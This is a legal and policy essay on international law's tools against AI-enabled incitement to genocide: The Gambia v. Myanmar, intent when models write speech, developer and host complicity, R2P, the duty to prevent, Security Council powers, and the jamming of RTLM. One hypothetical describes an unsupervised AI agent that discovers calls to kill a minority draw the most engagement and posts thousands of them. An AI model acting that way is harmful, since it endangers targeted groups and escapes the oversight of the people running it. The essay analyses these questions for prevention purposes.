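| Covenant, Article 20(2) | Advocacy of hatred that incites discrimination, hostility or violence | No, but under the Rabat test harm must be likely | The speaker must intend to incite the audience, under the Rabat test |
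| Inducing another crime under the Rome Statute | Any speech that leads someone to commit it | Yes, or at least an attempt | The speaker must mean to bring about the crime, or know that it will follow |

An operator who uses AI to incite ethnic cleansing might therefore commit no international crime until people start to leave their homes. A state that wants to stop the system before then would have to rely on something other than international criminal law.

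### The Gambia v. Myanmar

The most important recent ruling on incitement concerns a social media campaign. In November 2019, The Gambia sued Myanmar at the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN court that settles disputes between states, over Myanmar's treatment of the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority. On November 19, 2026, in *The Gambia v. Myanmar* (2026), the ICJ found Myanmar responsible for committing genocide, its first such finding against any state. It rejected the claim that Myanmar had also directly and publicly incited genocide.

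The killings took place in northern Rakhine State during what Myanmar's military called clearance operations. The Court accepted an estimate of at least 10,000 deaths, according to *The Rohingya genocide ruling, explained*, a guide to the judgment. More than 700,000 Rohingya fled to Bangladesh in 2017, and soldiers and others partly or wholly destroyed about 392 villages. Myanmar argued that its forces were fighting an armed group, the Arakan Rohingya Salvation Army, which had attacked police and army posts. The Court agreed that the attacks had happened but found much of the military's conduct inconsistent with a counter-insurgency campaign.

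#### What the military did on Facebook

The military was also running a propaganda campaign. *The ICJ Has Ruled on Myanmar's Genocide. What About Facebook?* (Solomon, 2026) summarises the evidence on what the Court called the "Facebook Military Network", 43 pages that the military ran or had links to. The page of the commander-in-chief's office had about 2.9 million followers. Between July and December 2017, 36 of the pages published more than 10,000 items of hate speech portraying the Rohingya as animals and a threat to the survival of Buddhism.

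Many readers would not have known who was behind these pages. In a 2024 analysis, UN investigators found that some of them appeared to be about celebrities or entertainment. The investigators linked them to the military through shared administrators and internet addresses. According to Maryknoll Magazine's *International Court* (2026), The Gambia's lawyers told the Court that hundreds of military operatives had worked on the campaign through fake accounts. The lawyers divided the propaganda into six themes and said it had reached millions of people. Facebook removed many of the military's accounts only in 2018, after most of the violence.

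The Gambia argued before the ICJ that anti-Rohingya speech was incitement to genocide and not just hatred. According to *Myanmar’s Rohingya people called ‘Muslim dogs’ before attacks, ICJ hears* (Johnson, 2026), one of its lawyers, Jessica Jones, cited military officials who had called the Rohingya "Muslim dogs" and said they should become extinct. She also cited a Facebook video from August 2017 in which, she said, a soldier clearly encouraged genocidal violence.

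#### Evidence of intent, but not incitement

The Court considered the hate speech both as evidence of why the military had attacked the Rohingya and as a possible breach of the Convention in itself. On the first point, it decided by nine votes to six that Myanmar's forces had acted with intent to destroy a substantial part of the Rohingya population. deHahn (2026), in *International Court of Justice's judgment on Myanmar's genocide of Rohingya people*, groups the Court's reasons under four headings: discrimination against the Rohingya, the selective targeting of their villages, attacks on the foundations of the group such as sexual violence and the killing of children, and the scale and organisation of the operations. Under the first heading, the Court found that the hate speech had presented the Rohingya as "subhuman" and dangerous, and had helped create a climate in which people could target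 them for destruction.

The Court rejected The Gambia's incitement claim by fourteen votes to one. The claim concerned the incitement of private persons, not of the soldiers whose acts the Court had already attributed to the state. The judges accepted that the posts had encouraged hatred and violence, but they were not satisfied that whoever made the posts intended to destroy the Rohingya, or that the posts were "a direct appeal for the commission of genocide".

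The same posts could help prove genocide without being incitement to it, because evidence of intent only has to strengthen the overall inference. The Court inferred the military's intent from many facts taken together, including the posts. For the incitement claim, the posts themselves had to meet every element of the offence, and dehumanising language can show how a military sees its victims without being a call to kill them.

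The finding on intent is easier to question than the finding on directness. If the armed forces meant to destroy the Rohingya in August 2017, they plausibly had the same aim in the propaganda they put out in the same months. But the people running the pages may only have wanted to win public support for the operations or to justify them afterwards. Even if they shared the aim of destroying the Rohingya, The Gambia would still have needed posts that called for genocide.

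The vote also shows that the decision on incitement did not depend on doubts about whether genocide took place. At least eight of the nine judges who found Myanmar responsible for genocide must have voted against the incitement claim.

#### The standard of proof and the dissent

The Court requires "fully conclusive" proof in genocide cases. Marko Milanovic explains in *Did the Court Change its Approach to Defining or Proving Genocidal Intent* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) that the Court reaffirmed this standard although Judge Hilary Charlesworth had urged it to reconsider. In his view, the standard is in practice the same as proof beyond reasonable doubt. The Court treated the findings of a UN fact-finding mission with some caution because the mission had looked only for reasonable grounds to believe its conclusions. It gave considerable weight to another UN body, the Independent Investigative Mechanism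 for Myanmar, which collects evidence to a criminal standard.

The six judges who voted against the finding of genocide said in a joint dissent that they had no doubt the military had committed serious human rights violations. But a finding of genocide requires that intent to destroy the group be the only reasonable explanation for what happened, and they thought the military might instead have wanted to drive the Rohingya out or punish them collectively.

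This disagreement matters for incitement because both sides in the case accepted the dominant interpretation of "destroy," which requires an intent to destroy the group physically or biologically (Deen-Racsmány, 2026, *The Gambia v. Myanmar and the Nature of Genocidal “Intent to Destroy”*). A campaign urging people to expel a minority does not meet this definition, even though expulsion on that scale would usually involve killing.

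#### Responses to the judgment

Myanmar's government called the ruling unfair and a "great disappointment" (AFP, *Myanmar says international court's genocide ruling unfair*, 2026). Some lawyers with no stake in the case also have reservations. Cohen and Shany (2026) argue in *Gambia v. Myanmar* that the Court's approach makes it hard to tell genocide apart from ethnic cleansing and crimes against humanity, and may not make the Convention more protective. If they are right, the boundaries of incitement could also become less clear, since the offence depends on what counts as genocide. A prosecutor might then argue that a call for violent expulsion was a call for genocide, though the Court's treatment of the Facebook posts gives that argument little support.

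Solomon argues that the law is too narrow, because a state-coordinated campaign helped create the conditions for genocide without meeting the legal definition of incitement. He thinks legal and regulatory frameworks need to change to deal with this. The Court also had no power to rule on the conduct of Facebook's owner, Meta, because only states can be parties to its cases.

A broader offence would cover more campaigns like Myanmar's, but also more speech by people who are angry but not calling for anyone's death. Governments accused of atrocities could use it too. Myanmar presented its operations as a response to terrorism, and it could easily have described Rohingya activists abroad as inciting violence.

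The judgment sets a demanding precedent for a state considering action against an AI system. An operator could use a model to produce 10,000 posts comparing a minority to animals while soldiers burned that minority's villages, and the posts might still not count as incitement to genocide. They would be a serious warning sign, and perhaps useful evidence later. To justify stopping the system at that point, the state would have to rely on a broader rule or a political commitment.

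### Whose intent counts when a model writes the words?

The people in these cases spoke or wrote for themselves, or ran organisations whose staff did. When an operator uses a language model, the wording may come from the software. The ICC can prosecute only human beings, and the offence requires an intent to destroy a group, which courts have no established way of attributing to a model.

Having a model write the speech should not protect the operator in most cases. If a militia's media officer asks a model for a speech urging people to kill their neighbours, then reads it and posts it, the words are the officer's as much as if a human assistant had written them. Liability depends on whether the person who published the appeal meant it to provoke genocide, regardless of who drafted it.

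In December 2025, the ICC prosecutor's office published a policy on cyber-enabled crimes. The policy applies the Rome Statute's existing crimes to conduct that people carry out or assist with computers. It creates no new crimes, because a prosecutor has no power to do so. Someone who incites genocide with AI-written posts would therefore face the same charge as a radio presenter who does so on air. The policy explains how the prosecutor interprets the statute, but it does not bind the judges.

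Intent becomes harder to prove as an operator leaves more decisions to an AI agent. Suppose an operator tells an agent to build support for a militia and lets it write and post without supervision. The agent tests different messages, finds that calls to kill members of a minority get the most replies, and posts thousands of them. An operator who never asked for or saw these messages may have been reckless, but recklessness is not intent to destroy a group. If the operator learns what the agent is doing and leaves it running, a court could more easily infer intent. Knowledge alone would not be conclusive, but letting the agent run for weeks while watching the results would be strong evidence.

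AI can also make intent easier to prove. In the Myanmar case, judges had to infer the military's intent from the pattern of its attacks. An operator has to tell a model what to write, and those instructions may state the purpose openly. A request for a message that will persuade young men in a named town to attack the mosque on Friday is better evidence of intent than most prosecutors get. A company that hosts the model may have a record of the request. If the operator runs an open-weight model on a private machine, the only record, if any, may be on the operator's own disk.

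The requirement that incitement be public could exclude some of the most persuasive uses of AI. In the experiments on persuasion, conversations had the larger effects, and a conversation between one person and a chatbot looks private. Under *Kalimanzira*, urging one listener at a time to join a massacre would probably not be direct and public incitement. But if the operator opens the chatbot to anyone who clicks on a link, and it makes the same appeal to 50,000 people, that is closer to a broadcast. A court could reasonably decide this either way. Even if it found the conversations private, the operator could still be guilty of inducing genocide if one of those people took part in it.

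The directness requirement raises different problems. A model can write in local slang and use coded terms its audience already knows. *Akayesu* allows judges to treat such terms as direct, but outsiders would need quick help from people who know the language and the conflict well to recognise them. A fabricated video of Tutsi fighters killing Hutu children may not count as direct incitement if it contains no appeal, because viewers have to draw the conclusion themselves. It could qualify if a caption told them to strike first.

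### Can a developer or host be complicit?

Complicity means knowingly helping someone else commit a crime. The closest historical parallel to an AI company may be a supplier of goods with ordinary uses. In 1946, a British military court in Hamburg convicted Bruno Tesch, whose firm sold the pesticide Zyklon B to the SS, and his deputy, Karl Weinbacher. The gas had legitimate uses in killing lice, so the case depended on whether the two men knew the SS was using it to kill people. The court concluded that they did and sentenced both to death.

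A developer that releases a general-purpose model to the public is much further removed from any crime. It usually doesn't know who will use the model or for what, especially if the model is open-weight, and knowing that someone may misuse it is not the same as knowing about a particular crime. It would be different if a developer trained a model specifically to produce propaganda for a militia that it knew was carrying out massacres.

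A hosting company is more exposed, because it can see what its customers are doing and stop them. Suppose a company receives credible evidence that a customer is using its service to call for the killing of a minority, confirms it, and keeps the account open because the customer pays well. The tribunals for Rwanda and the former Yugoslavia would normally have asked whether the company's managers knew they were helping and whether the help had a substantial effect. The Rome Statute is stricter, requiring that a person who aids a crime do so for the purpose of facilitating it. A manager who only wants the customer's money may not have that purpose.

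Under a separate rule in the statute, a person can be guilty of contributing to a crime by a group with a common plan if they contribute intentionally and know what the group intends. That rule might apply to the manager if genocide happens or the group attempts it. The law is less clear if no one acts on the incitement, because the statute lists incitement among the ways of taking part in a crime rather than among the crimes themselves. Judges would have to decide whether a person can be guilty of helping with incitement alone.

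Nahimana's conviction offers another possible route, through a superior's duty to control subordinates. This duty would apply to the head of a propaganda unit whose staff use AI to incite genocide. It would not easily apply to a hosting company's executives, since the customers are not their subordinates. A model does not count as a subordinate either, even though it follows instructions, because a superior is responsible for crimes that subordinates commit and a model cannot commit a crime.

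These rules apply to individuals. The ICC has no jurisdiction over companies, although some countries' criminal laws allow prosecutors to charge them. States can be complicit under the Genocide Convention, but the ICJ held in 2007, in a case between Bosnia and Serbia, that a state must at least know that the people it is helping intend to destroy a group. A government would not meet that standard just because one of the millions of rented servers on its territory was used for incitement. If the government pays for the server and writes the messages, it is committing incitement itself rather than being complicit in someone else's.

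### Punishing a speaker and acting abroad

The Genocide Convention requires governments to have laws against incitement to genocide, and Article VI provides for trials in the state where the act took place or before an international court that has jurisdiction. Neither provision allows a state to enter another country's territory, or its computers, to stop an operator there from using an AI system to incite genocide, even when the evidence is clear.

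The location of online incitement is uncertain because an operator may type the instructions in one country, run the model in another and reach readers in a third. In 2018, ICC judges decided that the court had jurisdiction over the deportation of the Rohingya, although Myanmar is not a member, because the victims had crossed into Bangladesh, which is. A prosecutor might similarly argue that incitement takes place partly where people read it. If judges agreed, the court could try operators in more cases. It would still depend on governments to arrest them, and a prosecution would not shut down the AI system.

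The ICJ also addresses its orders to the state responsible for the conduct. In January 2020, it unanimously ordered Myanmar to prevent genocidal acts and preserve evidence (Global Centre for the Responsibility to Protect, *The Concluding Stage of The Gambia v Myanmar Genocide Case*, 2026). In January 2024, in South Africa's case against Israel, it ordered Israel to prevent and punish incitement to genocide, a measure discussed on Just Security's podcast the same day. That order was interim and did not decide whether Israel had breached the Genocide Convention. The Court did not authorise another state to silence the speakers in either case.

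The Gambia's case established that a state far from the violence can sue. Myanmar had not directly harmed The Gambia, but in 2022 the Court let the case proceed because every party to the Convention has an interest in seeing the others comply. If a host state were itself using an AI system to incite genocide, any other party could in principle sue it, unless the host state had opted out of the Court's jurisdiction over such disputes. The suing state could also ask the Court for an urgent order telling the host state to stop. The Court took about two months to rule on such a request in The Gambia's case and four weeks in South Africa's. Even four weeks would be very late if the killing moved as fast as it did in Rwanda.

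Courts also rely on a degree of certainty that is rarely available in advance. The ICJ had seven years to examine what Myanmar did, and its judges still split nine to six on whether it was genocide. Someone deciding whether to disable a system this week would have a few intercepted messages and perhaps an intelligence report. Demanding conclusive proof before asking a company to close an account would be unreasonable. Overriding another state's authority is much more serious, and the law on incitement does not say what evidence would be enough for it, because its purpose is to decide whom to punish.

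## Do the Responsibility to Protect and the duty to prevent genocide authorise outsiders to act?

The Responsibility to Protect (R2P) and the duty to prevent genocide can each give a state a strong reason to use powers it already has, but neither lets it act inside another country on its own initiative. The UN Security Council could authorise a state to act there if the Council's members agreed. Both commitments aim to stop mass killing before it happens, so they look like a better basis for early action than the law on incitement. R2P covers all four atrocity crimes but is only a political promise, while the duty to prevent genocide binds every party to the Genocide Convention but covers only genocide.

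### What governments agreed in 2005

World leaders set out R2P in two paragraphs of the 2005 World Summit Outcome, a resolution of the UN General Assembly. In paragraph 138, each state accepts a responsibility to protect "its populations" from the four atrocity crimes. This responsibility includes preventing the crimes and "their incitement". Other states should encourage and help each state to meet it.

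In paragraph 139, governments accept a responsibility to use diplomatic, humanitarian and other peaceful means through the UN to help protect people in other countries. They promise less on coercion, declaring only that they are "prepared" to take collective action through the Security Council, which decides case by case, and in line with the UN Charter. Such action also requires that peaceful means be inadequate and that national authorities be "manifestly failing" to protect their populations from the four crimes.

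A government that lets calls for massacre spread at home neglects a responsibility it accepted in paragraph 138. But paragraph 139, which sets the condition for coercion, does not mention incitement and requires a failure to protect people from the crimes themselves. One could argue that such a government is already failing the intended victims, since protection is useless once they are dead. The text allows that reading, but governments did not make incitement a separate trigger when they could have.

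The drafters were mainly thinking of governments that attack or abandon their own people, and an AI system on foreign servers fits this model badly. Suppose an operator rents a server in a stable country and uses it to incite a massacre in a neighbouring one. The host state is not failing to protect its own people, because they are in no danger. The state at risk may be doing everything it can but have no power over the server. Read literally, paragraph 139 applies to neither government. The paragraph fits much better when a government runs the system at home against a minority of its own people.

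### Three pillars, but no new right to use force

In 2009, Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon divided the commitment into three pillars. The United Nations' *Responsibility to protect* (2025) lists them as the state's own responsibilities, international assistance, and "timely and decisive response". Under the first pillar, a state at risk from AI-generated incitement might prosecute operators on its territory and warn the public about fabricated videos. Under the second, other countries could lend it linguists and forensic analysts, or put it in touch with the right people at a foreign AI company. The third ranges from mediation and public criticism to sanctions and, if the Security Council agrees, armed force.

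Governments do not need R2P to take the mildest of these measures, because any government may ask a company to close an account or ask a host state to investigate. R2P gives them a reason to ask, and makes it more embarrassing for another government to refuse. It puts less pressure on companies, which were not parties to the 2005 agreement.

R2P creates no new right to use force. The General Assembly can't change the Charter by resolution, and paragraph 139 requires governments to follow the Charter, which forbids force against another state except in self-defence or with the Security Council's authority. The Canadian-sponsored commission that introduced R2P in 2001 left open what should happen if the Council failed to act, but in 2005 governments agreed that only the Council could authorise force under R2P. During the negotiations, the United States objected to wording that would have obliged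 the Council to intervene.

### What the Security Council could order

The UN Security Council must first find a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. Since the 1990s it has often treated atrocities inside a single country as a threat to the peace. Article 41 of the Charter then allows it to order measures short of armed force, including cutting economic relations and interrupting "rail, sea, air, postal, telegraphic, radio, and other means of communication". UN members must carry out these decisions, even if another treaty requires otherwise.

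A language model is less obviously a means of communication than a social network or messaging app, because it writes messages but something else delivers them. That probably doesn't matter, since Article 41 only gives examples. In *Tadić* (1995), appeals judges at the UN's Yugoslavia tribunal held that the Council could set up a criminal court under the article, even though it does not mention courts, because it allows any measure that does not involve the use of force. On that reasoning, the Council could also order states to shut down an AI service.

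The Security Council could order the host state to disconnect a particular server, or order every state to stop its companies from selling the operator access to models, cloud computing or chips. It could also freeze the operator's assets, and it has imposed sanctions for inciting violence before, including in Côte d'Ivoire. But the Council normally gives its orders to states, so a hosting company might do nothing until its government turned the order into domestic law. If the operator runs an open-weight model on a private machine, someone would also have to find the machine.

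Article 41 less clearly allows the Council to authorise one state to break into a server in another. It seems broad enough to cover an operation that only interrupts a service, since that involves no armed force in the ordinary sense. If the operation would cause physical damage, Article 42, which covers action by air, sea or land forces, would be a safer legal basis.

The Council can also make mistakes. In 2008 the European Union's highest court annulled an EU asset freeze against Yassin Abdullah Kadi, a Saudi businessman whom a Council committee had put on its terrorism sanctions list, because he had never had a fair chance to answer the evidence. If an operator hijacked someone's cloud account, the account's owner could have the same complaint. A broad order could also hurt the people it is supposed to protect, because aid agencies use cloud services. In the United Nations report of April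 2026, Guterres asks that sanctions take account of their effects on humanitarian relief.

### The veto and the General Assembly

A Council decision on sanctions or force needs nine votes out of fifteen, with none of the five permanent members voting against. In November 2024, fourteen members voted for a draft resolution calling for an end to the fighting in Sudan and better protection of civilians, but Russia vetoed it.

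The veto is likely to be a bigger obstacle to action against an AI system than it was to action against RTLM. Rwanda had a seat on the Council in 1994, but no veto. The companies behind the leading AI models are mostly in the United States and China, and Russia's military intelligence service has paid for an AI propaganda server. All three are permanent members, and each could veto an order against its own companies or agencies.

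France and Mexico have asked the permanent members of the Security Council to give up the veto voluntarily in cases of mass atrocity. A separate code of conduct commits its signatories, permanent members or not, to support credible Council action against atrocity crimes. France and the United Kingdom have signed the code, but the other three permanent members, which are the most likely to protect an AI system, have not.

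If a veto blocks the Council, the General Assembly can take up the matter under the 1950 Uniting for Peace resolution. Nine Council members can call an emergency session, and no veto applies to that vote. The Assembly met on Ukraine this way in February 2022 despite Russia's opposition. The Assembly can then recommend collective measures, including armed force only if there has been a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. Online incitement would more likely count as a threat to the peace, for which the Assembly could recommend sanctions or other peaceful measures.

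A General Assembly recommendation does not bind anyone, so the Assembly could not compel the host state to disconnect the server. Its recommendation probably would not make an otherwise unlawful cyber operation legal either. The Assembly could urge states to deny the operator computing services, and many could do so lawfully because they control what their own companies sell. The vote would also have some value because, if 120 governments asked a company to close an account, they would have a much better claim to speak for the world than one government with an interest in the conflict.

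### What governments said about AI and incitement in 2026

In his April report, Guterres discusses AI and incitement in neighbouring paragraphs but does not connect them. He mentions AI alongside drones and digital warfare as a feature of modern conflict. He describes disinformation, hate speech and incitement as tools of conflict that endanger civilians, peacekeepers and aid workers. He suggests largely domestic responses, such as national prevention strategies, independent media and work by civil society. His 2025 report raised a problem more specific to AI, that it can be hard to establish who deployed the technology. He was writing about the battlefield, but it can also be hard to establish who deployed a network of invented personas.

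Governments debated the 2026 report at the General Assembly on July 6. According to the Global Centre for the Responsibility to Protect's *Summary of the 2026 UN General Assembly Plenary Meeting* (2026), 50 states and two regional organisations spoke on behalf of 89 countries. Eleven speakers, representing 18 states, mentioned the risks of new technologies or false information. The Centre describes this as an increase. Sixteen speakers and the EU warned about hate speech and incitement.

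South Korea made the most direct link between AI and atrocity prevention. Its representative said that technologies such as AI "are reshaping how atrocity crimes are incited, planned and committed", and asked the UN's genocide prevention office for guidance on adapting early warning systems. Adapted systems would help outsiders notice an incitement campaign sooner, but would give them no new power to stop it. The representative also wanted R2P to remain limited to the four atrocity crimes.

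The United Nations' *General Assembly*, an automatic transcript of the debate, records several other supporters of R2P. Estonia, speaking for the eight Nordic and Baltic countries, named AI and incitement among the dangers of modern conflict and insisted that technological change does not weaken existing legal obligations. Senegal described the dangers in much the same way. The EU, which did not mention AI, called action against incitement "a prevention imperative" as well as a matter of free expression, and urged the Assembly to use Uniting for Peace when the Council can't act.

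Other governments were more concerned about how outsiders might use R2P. Türkiye's representative said putting R2P into practice should not create new legal obligations. Pakistan's representative called for a firm stand against hate speech and Islamophobia, but complained that the world ignores atrocities under foreign occupation while outside interference undermines governments elsewhere. Nigeria's representative warned against violating the Charter's rules on force and intervention, and appeared to argue that a crisis must cross a border before anyone can invoke R2P. The 2005 text does not set this condition, though incitement from a foreign server would arguably meet it. None of the three representatives mentioned AI.

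Cuba, Iran, Nicaragua, North Korea and Russia also spoke. Several of these governments have opposed R2P for years, and Cuba has repeatedly asked who gets to decide that a state is failing its people. In 2021, 15 states, including China, Russia, Cuba and North Korea, voted against making R2P a regular item on the Assembly's agenda. Indonesia voted against it too, but in the 2026 debate its representative said that "safeguarding the R2P" would restore trust in the UN system.

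Critics and supporters came closest to agreeing about double standards. Twenty speakers, representing 68 states, raised the situation in Gaza and the Occupied Palestinian Territory and argued that R2P must be applied consistently to be credible. A government that used R2P to justify disabling a rival's AI system while ignoring an ally's would face the same criticism.

### The duty to prevent genocide

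More than 150 states are parties to the Genocide Convention. In Article I, they "undertake to prevent and to punish" genocide. In *Bosnia v. Serbia* (2007), the ICJ explained what the promise to prevent means. Bosnian Serb forces killed more than 7,000 Bosnian Muslim men and boys in July 1995 after capturing Srebrenica. The Court found that Serbia had neither committed the genocide nor been complicit in it, but held by twelve votes to three that Serbia had breached its duty to prevent the genocide.

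The duty begins when a state learns, or should normally have learned, of a serious risk of genocide, even if genocide is not certain. The state must then use "all means reasonably available" to prevent genocide as far as possible. The Court judges the state's effort, so a state that tries properly and fails has not breached the duty. But a state cannot excuse doing nothing by showing that its own efforts would have failed, because several states together might have succeeded.

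How much a state must do depends on its capacity to influence the people likely to commit genocide. The Court listed as factors the state's distance from the events and the strength of its political and other links with those people. A distant state with no such links would therefore have to do far less. Serbia had supplied the Bosnian Serb army with money and weapons, and its leaders knew how much hatred there was around Srebrenica, but it could not point to anything it had done to prevent the killing.

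The Court added that a state may act only within the limits of international law. This is crucial for cross-border action because the duty to prevent genocide does not require unlawful measures or make them lawful. It requires a state to use the lawful powers it already has. Serbia, for example, could have threatened to cut off the army's funding without breaking any law.

The duty to prevent genocide has one advantage over the law on incitement as a tool for prevention, in that it depends on the risk of genocide rather than the exact wording of a message. The Myanmar military's Facebook posts did not qualify as incitement, but posts like them could help show another government that the risk was serious. That government might then have to act against the campaign, while respecting freedom of expression.

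### What the Myanmar judgment changed

Under the 2007 judgment, a state's duty to prevent genocide began as soon as there was a serious risk, but the state could breach it only if genocide took place. The Court based the second point on a general rule that a state breaches a duty to prevent an event when the event occurs. The judgment therefore left a gap, because a government could ignore an obvious warning and escape responsibility if someone else stopped the killers in time.

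The Court returned to the question in its Myanmar ruling, in paragraphs 471–488 of *Application of the Convention on the Prevention and Punishment* (ICJ, 2026). Milanovic, writing on EJIL: Talk!, finds only one clear departure from the Court's earlier case law in the judgment, and it concerns the duty to prevent genocide. Pavlopoulos (2026) writes in *The Obligation to Prevent Genocide* that the Court now recognises that a state may breach this duty when there is a serious risk of genocide. The Court thus appears to have dropped the requirement that genocide actually occur.

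A host state that ignored good evidence about an AI system could then be in breach before anyone died, or even if the massacre never happened. Another government could bring a case while the killing could still be prevented. It might also try to justify countermeasures earlier, although it is disputed whether a state that has suffered no direct injury may take them.

The finding against Myanmar itself is less useful as a guide for distant states. *ICJ – The Gambia v. Myanmar*, a case summary by the Independent Investigative Mechanism for Myanmar (IIMM), explains that Myanmar failed to prevent genocide by individuals acting alongside its security forces. Myanmar was operating on its own territory with its soldiers present, so its capacity to influence those individuals was hardly in doubt. A state whose only link to a genocide is a rented server in a data centre is in a very different position.

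Any party to the Genocide Convention can complain about a breach, as the International Court of Justice confirmed in *Application of the Genocide Convention* (2022) when it let The Gambia's case proceed. However, China and the United States, where most of the leading AI companies are based, have both entered reservations to the article that gives the Court jurisdiction, so no one can use that article to sue them without their consent.

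### What the host state and the company's home state must do

Neither the Convention nor *Bosnia v. Serbia* mentions computer services, so a host state's duties have to be derived from the general test. A host state usually has many lawful options. Its police can seize a server and preserve the records, its courts can order a hosting company to cut off a customer, and its prosecutors can charge an operator who lives there.

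The host state may not know that the system exists, though, since no government can monitor every privately run model on its territory. But it can no longer plausibly claim ignorance if the state at risk sends it the server's address, translated examples of the messages and evidence that armed groups are preparing an attack. Even an informal request is therefore worth documenting carefully.

The duty to prevent genocide also seems to cover a host state that has no contact with the killers but controls a server on its soil that they use. The state might argue that the Court's test concerns influence over people, but that reading seems too narrow. Disconnecting the server may take one phone call and, if the evidence is good, is surely a means reasonably available to the state, whereas searching every home computer in the country would not be. The operator might move the model to another country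 within hours, but under the 2007 judgment this would not excuse the host state from trying, and officials in the next country would have the same duty once they knew.

The home state of the company that developed the model or sells access to it has authority over that company, even if it has no control over the server. It could warn the company, investigate it or, if domestic law allows, order it to close the operator's account wherever the hardware is. Once a developer has released a model's weights, it can't recall them, and its home state can do much less. The state could still help to trace the operator or ask download sites to remove a version made for the campaign.

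Arms exports offer a partial comparison. In 2024, Nicaragua asked the ICJ to order Germany to stop supplying arms to Israel, partly on the basis of the duty to prevent genocide. The Court voted fifteen to one against issuing an emergency order, but it declined to dismiss the case and reminded all states of their obligations when they transfer arms to parties to a conflict. A supplier's home state can therefore face questions about the exports it allows. The Court has not decided whether this extends to general-purpose software, which is much harder to connect to a particular killing than a shipment of shells.

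When the United States joined the Convention, it declared that nothing in the treaty requires action that its Constitution prohibits, which further complicates action against US companies. US law already makes direct and public incitement to genocide a crime, so the government would have a stronger case against an operator who openly calls for extermination. An order barring a company from producing dehumanising posts that contain no such call could well fail in a US court, though the company could still close the account itself.

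The Convention's duty also covers only genocide. If the operator is inciting ethnic cleansing or other crimes against humanity, outsiders need a different rule. Governments are negotiating a treaty on crimes against humanity, and twelve speakers in the July debate, representing 72 states and the EU, stressed its importance. The International Law Commission, the UN body of legal experts that wrote the draft, included a duty to prevent these crimes "in conformity with international law", the same limit the ICJ set in 2007.

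Russia tried to get around that limit when it invaded Ukraine in February 2022, claiming that it had to stop a genocide in the east of the country. The following month, the ICJ ordered it to suspend the invasion, by thirteen votes to two. The judges doubted that the Convention authorises one state to use force in another to prevent an alleged genocide. The Court never settled the question, because in 2024 it decided that it had no jurisdiction over that part of Ukraine's case. The 2007 limit applies to every unlawful measure, including those far less drastic than an invasion, such as interrupting a server. A state that wants to enter the server would therefore still need the host state's consent, a Council decision or some other rule that permits it.

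## What happened when outsiders silenced hate broadcasts?

Outsiders have silenced foreign broadcasters by bombing them, by using powers under a peace agreement and by acting through the UN Security Council. In Rwanda, they considered silencing broadcasts but took no action. These are the closest historical precedents for disabling an AI system used for incitement, although all involve radio or television.

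### Why the United States did not jam RTLM

During the Rwandan genocide, campaigners asked the United States to jam the radio station RTLM by transmitting on its frequency so that listeners could not make out the programme. *Rwandan Genocide and the International Law of Radio Jamming* (Metzl, 1997) quotes a request that the U.S. Committee for Refugees, an advocacy group, made on May 3, 1994, four weeks into the killing. Military personnel had told the group that US forces could jam the station almost immediately.

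Two days later Frank Wisner, the third-ranking official at the Pentagon, advised the White House against jamming the broadcasts. He called it "an ineffective and expensive mechanism that will not accomplish the objective", according to The Independent's *America 'in touch with genocide suspect' as UN force left Rwanda*. Rwanda is mountainous, and the only suitable aircraft was slow and vulnerable. Ferroggiaro (2001), editor of a collection of declassified US documents on the genocide, notes that Wisner thought it "wiser" to help the relief effort.

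Senator Edward Kennedy raised the matter again on June 1. The Pentagon's internal reply, dated June 9 and included in the Department of Defense's *DoD Support for Humanitarian Efforts in Rwanda* (1994), gives the reasons in more detail. No ground station outside Rwanda could jam RTLM, so the United States would have to send Commando Solo, an aircraft that can jam broadcasts and transmit its own. It cost about $8,500 an hour to fly and would have to jam the station day and night until the massacres ended. Keeping one aircraft in the air at all times would have cost $204,000 a day, or about $20 million for the roughly 100 days of the genocide. The total would have been higher because the aircraft also needed a fairly secure area to fly in, but it would still have been small for a military operation.

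Government lawyers had also advised that the United States would violate international agreements on radio transmissions if it acted alone. Acting through the UN would probably require a mandate under Chapter VII of the Charter, which covers the Security Council's coercive powers. Officials expected that whoever did the jamming would no longer look neutral. The UN refused to jam Hutu extremist broadcasts to preserve its neutrality, according to Pentagon papers from that September in the Department of Defense's *Rwanda Taskforce Documents*.

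The legal obstacle to jamming was the rule on harmful interference. The treaties of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency that coordinates the use of radio frequencies, require all stations, "whatever their purpose", to avoid harmful interference with other members' services. Jamming is deliberate interference, and the rule has no exception for interference with stations that incite genocide. A 1936 convention, which the United States never joined, requires its parties to stop stations on their territory from inciting war against one another, but it gives outsiders no right to jam.

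The United States also had a political reason to defend the rule. It spent much of the Cold War objecting to Soviet jamming stations, of which there were about a thousand by 1949. Metzl questions whether a legal position designed to protect Western broadcasts from Soviet censors still made sense after 1991.

The legal objection was real, but the government could have tried to overcome it. A Security Council mandate would have taken precedence over the telecommunications treaties, and on June 22, less than two weeks after the Pentagon's reply, the Council authorised a French-led force in Rwanda under Chapter VII. The interference rule was also weakly enforced. In *Memorandum From the President’s Assistant for National Security Affairs (Kissinger)*, Kissinger told President Nixon that a formal complaint to the ITU about Soviet jamming would probably only increase publicity.

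It is harder to say whether jamming would have worked. Mann (1994) told State Department colleagues in *Rwandan Radios* that rebel shelling had reportedly knocked RTLM off the air on April 17. The station came back. One episode suggests that its messages could affect the killing from day to day. In mid-May, RTLM called for a halt, apparently because the UN's human rights chief was visiting, and human rights groups noted a marked drop in civilian deaths that day, but the organisers may have given the militias the same order in person. Most of the victims were probably already dead by the time Wisner wrote his memo. Even by the highest estimate, RTLM accounted for only about a tenth of participation in the killing.

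The Pentagon took a different approach in July 1995, when an anti-Tutsi station was broadcasting from near the border between Burundi and Zaire. Its officials suggested that, if the two countries could not find and destroy the station, the United States could help Burundi's government buy jamming equipment and could train its staff to use it. Burundi, the state at risk, would then have done the jamming itself, which would have made it harder to accuse the United States of intervening.

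### Seizing transmitters in Bosnia

Television helped to start the war in Bosnia. In spring 1992, Serbia's president, Slobodan Milošević, sent paramilitaries to seize a dozen Bosnian transmitters, and more than half of Bosnia's people began receiving Belgrade's television instead of Sarajevo's. The media scholar Monroe Price writes in *Information Intervention* (2000) that Belgrade aired invented stories of massacres of Serbs, and that Bosnian leaders begged US diplomats to jam the broadcasts, which nonetheless continued.

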